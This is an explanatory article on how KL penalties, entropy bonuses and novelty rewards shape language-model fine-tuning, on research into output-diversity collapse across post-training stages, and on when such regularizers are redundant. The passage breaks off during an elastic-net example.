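# Overlapping regularizers in language model fine-tuning: why a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and novelty rewards can each help

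## Fine-tuning with a reward, and the terms added to it

Fine-tuning with a reward comes late in a language model's training. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text and adjust it so that its outputs score higher on a numerical measure, the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form, the score comes from a second model that predicts human judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a program that checks the answer. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

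Developers often add terms called regularizers to the reward to restrain or shape the model during training. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, an entropy bonus keeps its outputs random, and novelty rewards favor outputs unlike earlier ones. These aims sound similar, which raises the question of why anyone would use more than one of them.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

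A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and pieces of words from which it builds text. Given a prompt x, the probability of an output y is a product with one factor per token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, hence the letter π. Ordinary training raises the probability of the tokens in a large body of text by minimizing the sum of −log π over those tokens. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, gives this loss. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses.

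That works when somebody can supply the good responses. Often it is easier to recognize a better answer than to write one, and Lambert describes preference data as a proxy for aims that nobody can express as a loss function. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 turns such choices into scores r:

P(the rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

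Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an output and produces such a score. Developers fit it to the raters' choices with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. A single score leaves out much of what people prefer. According to the accompanying lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people's preferences change over time, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score is therefore maximizing an imperfect stand-in for those preferences.

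Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop, as Lambert describes. The policy generates outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The updated policy generates the next batch. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, in memory to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

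Two algorithms account for much of this work. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a second network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come, and the optimizer raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take several optimization steps on each batch. To keep those steps from going too far, they clip the ratio between a choice's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the favored direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping gave an average normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no restraint. Using a KL penalty instead gave 0.74 at best. That penalty measured the distance from the policy just before each batch of updates, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF measures the distance from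 the fixed reference model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, does not use a value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes sampling a group of outputs for each question and calculating each output's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers to a problem are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward.

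Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )

where y₁ is the preferred output, π_ref the reference model and σ the S-shaped function of the Bradley–Terry formula. The reference model is thus built into the loss, and Lambert notes that β does the work here that the weight of a KL penalty does in RLHF.

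### Entropy and KL divergence on three outputs

Suppose a prompt allows only three outputs, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after some training the policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is: H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). With natural logarithms, the trained policy's entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802. For three outputs, entropy ranges from zero, when one output is certain, to log 3, about 1.099, when all are equally likely.

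The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. In this example it is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 = 0.085. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Lambert points out that it is not a true distance, though people often call it one. A distance would be the same in either order, but swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.092. The formula above, with the policy first, is called reverse KL.

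| Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 1.030 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.085 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.802 | 0.635 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.099 | 0.070 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.255 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The second and third rows have the same entropy because entropy does not depend on which output gets which probability. Their KL divergences differ by a factor of more than seven because the third row puts most of its probability on the output that is least likely under the reference model.

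Nobody can sum over every possible paragraph, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. They draw an output y from the policy and compute log π(y) − log π_ref(y). A draw of A contributes 0.336 and a draw of C contributes −0.693, and over many draws the average approaches 0.085.

### The general objective

With these quantities, the full objective for one prompt reads

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + λ · H(π) + Σᵢ wᵢ · E[Bᵢ(y)]

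where E is the average over outputs drawn from the policy, R is the reward, each Bᵢ is a novelty reward, and β, λ and the wᵢ are weights that the developer picks. Most training runs set some of the weights to zero. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used all of them at once to train a red-team model, which writes test prompts meant to draw toxic answers from another model.

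Developers use the KL penalty to keep text coherent and to stop the policy from producing outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. They use the entropy bonus to maintain exploration, so that the policy does not settle on an early success before it has tried the alternatives. They use novelty rewards to broaden coverage by encouraging outputs that training has not already produced, even if the old ones still earn the full reward.

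For example, suppose A and B both earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, with β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and no novelty reward. A policy that always gives A and a policy that splits evenly between A and B both have an expected reward of 1, so the reward alone does not favor keeping B. With the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, the first policy scores 1 − 0.069 + 0 = 0.931 and the second scores 1 − 0.026 + 0.007 = 0.981. The even split scores higher because it has both a smaller KL penalty and a larger entropy bonus.

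### The puzzle

That agreement arises because KL divergence contains the entropy of the policy, with a minus sign. A KL penalty of weight β therefore already contains an entropy bonus of weight β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) calls this the "Equivalence of KL Penalty and Entropy Bonus" and concludes that either one prevents mode collapse, the narrowing of a policy to a few favored outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists strong KL regularization among the common remedies, though it adds that collapse persists even under careful tuning. Novelty rewards have much the same purpose. On this account, a developer could pick one term, tune its weight and leave out the rest.

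Published ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time, suggest the opposite. Hong and colleagues kept the KL penalty throughout and found that an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards each helped, and that diversity was greatest when all were present. For training on checkable answers, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an entropy term improved test performance, and that a weight of 0.005 did better than 0.001. The comparison of weights rests on two preliminary runs, and it shows that more of this term helped, but not that only this term could have produced the improvement.

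GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under commonly used settings, the policy that maximizes a KL-regularized objective is itself concentrated on one kind of output. The effect of small reward differences that they describe is the same when entropy is the only regularizer. If they are right, this partly explains why adding another term can help, since that term might prevent the collapse that the first does not. Their result is compatible with the theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which guarantees every output a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues ask for a high probability on every high-reward output. A user would notice if this were missing, because an output with a positive probability can still be too unlikely ever to appear.

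### Mode collapse, entropy collapse and lost diversity

Much of the confusion about what the added terms prevent comes from using one name for several kinds of narrowing. For instance, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes mode collapse as convergence to a "low-entropy distribution over a small region of the output space" that loses diversity. Low entropy, concentration in a small region and loss of diversity can occur separately.

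Mode collapse here means concentration on one or a few kinds of output when others are equally good, so identifying it requires judging quality. In the table above, moving from the reference to an even split between A and B lowers the entropy from 1.030 to 0.693, but this is not mode collapse if C was a wrong answer. Moving from that split to A alone is mode collapse, because B was just as good. *Evaluation Blindness* also explains that mode collapse is easy to miss during training because each output still scores well, and the lost variety is visible only when many outputs are compared.

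Entropy collapse is a rapid drop in the average entropy of the policy's next-token distributions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) computes this average over the positions in sampled responses. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports the drop early in training across many runs without entropy control, along with a plateau in performance.

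Output diversity is how much a set of outputs to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the base model, before any post-training, as its baseline. Some loss of diversity is welcome, since a base model's variety includes its mistakes.

A policy can have low token entropy and still produce diverse solutions. Suppose a policy chooses among three opening words with equal probability, each leading to a different method of solving a problem, and then writes 99 more tokens with complete certainty. Its average token entropy is 1.099/100, or about 0.011 nats, which looks like total collapse on a training chart, yet it produces three different solutions. A policy that endlessly rewords a single solution has high token entropy but only one method.

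*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model whose token entropy collapsed during training while its semantic entropy, a measure of variety in reasoning strategies, stayed high. The paper's explanation is that most tokens in a solution are routine and the model becomes certain of them as it trains, which lowers the average entropy.

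By contrast, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy and diversity moved closely together. The researchers varied the weight of an entropy bonus while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and measured the diversity of its answers to competition mathematics problems. The rank correlation between entropy and diversity averaged 0.88 over four settings. However, their diversity measure counted short runs of words, so it registers new phrasing even when the solution method is the same. The two results are compatible if token entropy indicates how much the wording varies but is a poor guide to how much the ideas do.

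## How output diversity shrinks after fine-tuning

A base model, trained only to predict text, gives more varied answers than the chat and reasoning models that developers make from it. The further training that produces them, called post-training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training such as DPO or RLHF and, in recent models, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a novelty reward acts only in the stage whose objective includes it, so it matters which stage reduces variety.

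### Measuring how much outputs differ

The usual measures of output diversity score a set of several outputs to the same prompt, then average the scores over many prompts. They differ in how they define the difference between two outputs.

Distinct n-grams capture wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the more of them a set of outputs repeats, the lower it scores. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

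EADₙ = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here T is the total number of n-grams in all the outputs, U is the number of different ones, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from the vocabulary. Dividing by it keeps long outputs from scoring low merely because long texts repeat themselves. But EAD doesn't measure differences in meaning. It counts "The firm lost money" and "Its business ran at a loss" as completely different because they have no words in common.

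Sentence embeddings come closer to meaning. A separate network turns each output into a vector and places texts with similar meanings near each other. The embedding distance of a set is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs. This average does not reveal how many kinds of answer the set contains, which is the purpose of the Vendi score. To compute it, researchers take the table of cosine similarities between K outputs, divide it by K, find its eigenvalues λᵢ, and calculate

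Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of different outputs, from 1 when all are identical to K when no two have anything in common. For sixteen outputs, the two measures compare as follows:

| Sixteen outputs | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Fifteen identical, one unrelated | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Two unrelated answers, eight copies of each | 0.53 | 2 |
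| Sixteen answers, each moderately unlike every other | 0.53 | 7.7 |
| Sixteen unrelated answers | 1 | 16 |

The third and fourth rows have the same embedding distance, though one set holds two answers and the other sixteen variations.

Both measures miss differences that their underlying embeddings don't capture. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper on creative writing, looked instead at how each story opens and at its emotional arc. These features became uniform even in models trained with methods that were meant to preserve diversity and had succeeded on the usual metrics.

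Another measure uses a classifier that judges whether one output implies or contradicts another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* has a scale on which 0 means the outputs imply each other, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and anything above 1 means they tend to contradict each other. A high score may reflect a range of opinions or incoherence.

For tasks with checkable answers, diversity can also be measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never the rest, while another solves each problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with sixteen samples the first model stays at 50% and the second exceeds 99.99%. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) calls the rate at which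 extra samples solve new problems "functional diversity", and finds that token-level entropy fails to capture it. Because pass@k needs only one correct sample per problem, it doesn't measure whether a model can reach the right answer in more than one way.

### Early comparisons of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning

In 2023, most evidence that RLHF narrows a model's outputs came from particular settings and simple word-overlap scores. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this more broadly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by PPO against a reward model, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. They then sampled sixteen summaries per post from each model, for 500 posts.

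The RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much more alike than the supervised model's, by both wording and embedding distance. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference between the two models. When Kirk and colleagues compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post, the RLHF model was again less diverse, but only slightly. They read this as evidence that the model writes in a similar style whatever the prompt.

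The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws sixteen summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method uses the same reward model but doesn't change the policy's weights. Its summaries of different posts were about as diverse as the supervised model's, or more so, which suggests that the second result comes from the reinforcement learning itself and not from the reward model alone.

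When Kirk and colleagues increased the weight of the KL penalty, performance fell, as they expected, but so did the diversity of outputs for each prompt. A heavier penalty should restore some diversity, because it ties the policy to the supervised model, which was the more diverse of the two. This is their most awkward finding for anyone who relies on the penalty to preserve diversity, and they offered no explanation for it.

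The study has two limitations. On general instruction following, the same metrics showed no meaningful difference between the models, perhaps because the metrics are better suited to short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. More importantly, the comparison started from the supervised model, so it does not cover any diversity lost before that point.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues measured a series of models after each step of a controlled pipeline to find which stage reduces diversity. They separated the spread of the model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Later researchers cite their work for tracing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. Others attribute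 the collapse to DPO in storytelling and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

### Following one model family through post-training

These attributions come from different models, data and tasks. In April 2026 Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared the stages within one family, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The study covers thirteen checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from the same base model:

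- The Think line learns to reason at length before answering. Its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- The Instruct line answers directly. Its supervised stage uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and the same two further stages follow.
- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six variants with different rewards.

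The researchers sampled sixteen outputs per prompt on fifteen tasks, ranging from summarization, code and mathematics to stories and questions about contested values. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows how much embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
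|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning accounts for all of the net loss in output diversity. In the Instruct line, supervised fine-tuning and DPO together account for 61 of the 66 points lost. The two lines end with nearly the same diversity.

The range of meanings shrank. The Vendi score, averaged over tasks, fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of sixteen to about 1.8, and on grade-school mathematics it fell to 1.3. EAD held steady or rose. The two trends differ most for stories. In the Think line, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting only n-grams would have shown a gain in diversity, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model's stories use a much more varied vocabulary than the base model's but are far more alike.

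Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to their data. The Think line learned to imitate two related teachers that write in similar ways, so it reproduces a narrow mixture. Its diversity fell most on questions about values (78%) and common misconceptions (79%), where two teachers are least likely to cover the range of possible answers. This also explains why DPO appears to reduce diversity less in the Think line than in the other, since the Think model had little diversity left before DPO began.

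However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because supervised training in the Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model. The Instruct line's 38% loss is therefore what remained after training on broader data reversed part of a 62% loss. This still supports using broad data, since it suggests that further supervised training can restore some variety. The two lines also differ in answer format and in the order of training, and nobody has yet trained them from the same starting point while changing only the number of teachers.

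Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with tighter control over the training signal. They compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given a correct solution and, acting as teacher, scores each token of the model's own attempts. The correct solutions come from the model itself, so common approaches appear as demonstrations more often than rare ones. Because the teacher gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the solution it was given, rare correct solutions get less support than common ones and become rarer with each update.

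To count strategies directly, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on graphs in which several chains of nodes lead to the goal. Each chain belongs to a concept, such as birds or fruits, and some chains are shorter and easier than others. Self-distillation and GRPO both did well on graphs like those in training, but over 64 attempts per graph, the self-distilled model used the fewest concepts. It failed completely on a harder test set in which some of the chains were broken. On four sets of science questions, it beat GRPO at pass@1, but its accuracy rose less with additional samples. Both methods started from the same model and trained it on its own attempts, so the difference comes from the feedback. GRPO gave every correct attempt the same reward, while the teacher in self-distillation favored familiar ones.

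RL-Zero may have retained 93% of its diversity partly because training changed it little. On grade-school mathematics, its variants solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below the Think model's 93%. Larger changes need not reduce the overall spread, however. Longer training on code raised one variant's first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the embedding distance among its outputs stayed near the base model's (0.44 against 0.41). But that distance covers failed programs as well as working ones, and among the working programs it fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

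Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the uniformity. They made the Think models answer at once by supplying an empty reasoning trace. They conclude that diversity did not recover and that the loss therefore lies in the model's weights. Their per-task scores support this for mathematics and code but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But a judge model preferred only 13% of these summaries to the reference summary, down from 38%, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

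### Losing wrong answers, or losing right ones

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, as the summaries illustrate. Every figure so far therefore combines the removal of errors with any loss of variety among good answers.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, they computed the embedding distance among all sixteen outputs, and then among only the correct ones when there were at least two. If the distance falls among all outputs but not among the correct ones, the drop comes from the removal of errors; if both distances fall, the correct answers themselves have become more alike. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of the tasks. The last column divides the drop among correct outputs by the drop among all outputs.

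| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Share of the drop that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

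The diversity lost was nearly all error on HumanEval and nearly all real narrowing on IFEval. The paper's summary gives somewhat different figures for the share of the loss that was real narrowing: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's published scores, which imply 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model. If those scores are right, losing diversity on code is not reliably harmless.

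The method is less reliable where the base model is poor, because it drops prompts with fewer than two correct outputs. The base model's score among correct answers therefore comes only from problems it can already solve, which are probably the easy ones. Few problems remain on HumanEval, where it rarely succeeds. Easy problems may also have fewer different solutions, which would make both the base model's 0.123 and the 10% too low.

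A model whose correct answers are uniform can gain less from repeated sampling. Sampling many answers and taking a majority vote is a common way to improve reliability, but it helps only if the samples do not all make the same mistake. On algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The final Think and Instruct models show a similar pattern on HumanEval. Think leads at the first attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, but with sixteen attempts Instruct solves 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

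In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) draw a more favorable conclusion by counting only usable outputs. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the form of the input but leave the program's purpose open, and sampled 32 programs per task from Llama models. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input. Two programs count as different only if their results differ on at least one test. The diversity score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled.

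Suppose a base model produces 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and a tuned model produces 28, of which 14 are different. The score rises from 8/32 = 0.25 to 14/32 = 0.44, although half of the tuned model's valid programs are duplicates and none of the base model's were. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern. Every form of post-training scored higher than the base model, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored well above those with supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO scored only slightly higher than supervised fine-tuning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among valid programs only, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than supervised ones.

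The same reversal appeared in stories. A judge model rated the quality of each story and the overlap between pairs, and each pair's score was the product of the two qualities and the degree of difference. Preference-tuned models were clearly less diverse than supervised ones when only difference was measured, but more diverse when it was multiplied by quality. A large enough gain in quality can hide a halving of the difference. For example, two stories of quality 0.5 that differ by 0.8 score 0.2, while two of quality 0.9 that differ by only 0.4 score about 0.32.

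These results agree with those for Olmo 3 once we account for what each measure divides by. A tuned model produces more distinct working programs per sample, which helps someone who generates thousands of programs as training data and can discard the broken ones. But a person who asks for five story ideas may receive five competent versions of one idea, and an average that rises with competence will not show that loss of variety.

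### Open-ended questions and contested values

The evidence is more disputed for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing stories or giving opinions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites West and Potts (2025) for the finding that base models are more diverse than their aligned versions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied similarity between models as well as within them. For each open-ended question, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and selected the 50 most similar answers overall. These came from about eight different models on average, and from more than ten for some questions. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

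Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined this work and disputed much of it. Its best-known example is that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues could not confirm this by plotting the answers, clustering them again or having a language model label what each answer compares time to. They also object to the baseline, because *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, and answers to the same question will be more alike whatever the model. Some excess similarity remains in their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the larger claim is true.

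Neither paper measures models before and after fine-tuning, so the similarity could come from shared pretraining data as easily as from post-training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that the collapse can't be repaired at inference time alone, but the intervention they tested, removing reasoning, is much narrower than asking for variety.

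*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) examines whether a prompt can bring back what a model no longer offers on its own. It distinguishes default collapse from a loss of steerability. In default collapse, a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt does not specify any. A model that has lost steerability can no longer take another perspective on request. For example, a model that recommends meat dishes until the user mentions being vegan has a narrow default but is still steerable.

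Researchers trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. Each run demonstrated or rewarded answers from only one end. Models under supervised fine-tuning chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even on work and family, topics the training data had left out. This collapse in default answers also occurred with DPO and RLHF. The models were easy to steer toward either side at first, but became steadily harder to steer toward the untrained side.

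Most of this second loss was a loss of the ability to recognize which answers express a given perspective. When Dierking and colleagues described a perspective and asked which of two answers expressed it, the models usually failed on the same questions where they had failed to follow instructions. It was less common for a model to recognize the right answer but not give it. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability and left the models' default behavior mostly unchanged. So a perspective that seems to be missing from a set of samples can sometimes be recovered with a small amount of training, even if prompting doesn't recover it.

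In both RLHF and DPO, a stronger KL penalty toward the base model reduced the loss of steerability and helped preserve the alternatives. Kirk and colleagues saw the opposite in summarization. The difference in method may explain part of this. Dierking and colleagues permitted only two answers, so they could compute the reward and the KL term exactly, whereas Kirk and colleagues had to estimate both from sampled text. The reference models also differed. In the study by Dierking and colleagues, the penalty kept the model close to one that could still express both views.

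### How much is left for reinforcement learning to protect

The reference model is typically the checkpoint that enters reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning and sometimes DPO. If that checkpoint has already lost most of its output diversity, a KL penalty holds the policy close to a narrow distribution. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs, so even perfect training would not widen the distribution.

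An entropy bonus or a novelty reward does not tie the model to a reference model as a KL penalty does. But it can raise the probability of an output that training does not sample only indirectly, by making similar outputs more likely. If the base model solves a problem by a particular method one time in ten, that method appears at least once in a group of sixteen samples with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and the optimizer can then reinforce it. If supervised fine-tuning reduces the method's frequency to one in a thousand, the probability falls to 1.6%.

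Dang, Baek and colleagues report in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) that when reasoning models undergo supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rises while pass@k falls quickly, and that pass@k does not recover under later reinforcement learning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified problem with a fixed list of actions, that two standard algorithms, GRPO and the older REINFORCE, cannot restore diversity once it is lost. Real models sometimes recover a little diversity. In the Think line of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning restored about 4 points of the base model's diversity without a KL penalty.

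Regularizers can help preserve diversity during reinforcement learning if the model is still diverse when that stage begins. The Instruct line entered reinforcement learning with more variety on grade-school mathematics than the Think line, and the stage then removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on that task, again without a KL penalty. A KL penalty or a novelty reward might have prevented some of that loss, but neither could have prevented the 62% loss in the Think line before its reinforcement learning began. To reduce that earlier loss, Karouzos and colleagues recommend supervised data from more teachers with different training, though they expect this to slow the decline more than change the final level of diversity.

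## What makes two regularizers redundant, and how an ablation tests it

A developer may already use a KL penalty on a model that starts reinforcement learning with most of its output variety intact. Whether to add an entropy bonus or a novelty reward then depends on whether the new term does anything that changing the KL weight would not.

### Redundancy as reachability

Call the term already in use A and the candidate B, and write T(a, b) for the result of training with weight a on A and weight b on B. B is redundant given A if for every pair of weights (a, b) there is some weight a′ such that

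T(a′, 0) = T(a, b)

Two KL penalties against the same reference model, with weights 0.03 and 0.07, are redundant because they do exactly what one penalty of weight 0.1 does. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus are also redundant if the reference model gives all n outputs the same probability. Then KL(π‖π_ref) = log n − H(π), so a KL penalty of weight β plus an entropy bonus of weight λ has the same effect as a KL penalty of weight β + λ. No real language model gives all outputs the same probability, so this doesn't settle whether the two are redundant in actual training.

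Redundancy can also hold in only one direction. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) defines a similar relation between optimizers. One optimizer includes another if some choice of its settings reproduces the other's next update, at least in the limit, whatever the training history. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, includes plain gradient descent because the fraction can be zero, but plain gradient descent does not include momentum.

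The more general method can therefore never do worse when tuned well enough. The same is true of regularizers, since A with B includes A alone as the case b = 0. So a developer learns nothing about B from finding that the tuned pair does at least as well as A. B helps only if the pair beats A at A's best weight.

The word "result" in the definition can mean several things, and people who disagree about redundancy are sometimes using different ones:

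- **Same target distribution.** The policy that would maximize the objective with both terms is one that A alone could also have as its maximum. For a small set of outputs, this can be checked on paper.
- **Same path during training.** Every update is the same, which is much stricter. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent and momentum head for the same minimum, but momentum gets there faster. Fine-tuning often stops well short of the optimum, so the path affects which policy the developer ends up with.
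- **Same failure prevented.** Two terms may lead to different policies and still both rule out the problem that worried the developer. The claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus prevents mode collapse is of this kind. It could be true of two terms with very different targets.

### The elastic net

Linear regression offers a case small enough to solve by hand. A statistician predicts some quantity as a weighted sum of predictors and chooses the weights, called coefficients, that minimize the squared error. With many predictors and little data, the coefficients start to fit noise, so statisticians add a penalty on their size. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values. Both shrink the coefficients towards zero to prevent the same overfitting. Zou and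 Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, used the two together and minimized

squared error + p · Σ|bⱼ| + q · Σbⱼ²

Suppose predictors 1 and 2 are identical, like one temperature reading entered twice, and predictor 3 is unrelated to them and nearly useless. Let the squared error be (b₁ + b₂ − 2)² + (b₃ − 0.3)², plus a constant. The solutions are:

| Penalty | b₁ and b₂ | b₃ |
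|---|---|---|
| None | any pair with sum 2 | 0.3 |
| Lasso, p = 1 | any pair with sum 1.5, neither negative | 0 |
| Ridge, q = 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Both, p = q = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The lasso removes the useless predictor but does not determine how to divide the coefficient between the identical ones, because 1.5 + 0 and 0.75 + 0.75 give the same penalty. Ridge squares the coefficients, so it favors an even split: 0.75² + 0.75² is 1.125, while 1.5² is 2.25. But ridge never removes a predictor completely, since b₃ = 0.3/(1 + q) is above zero for every q.

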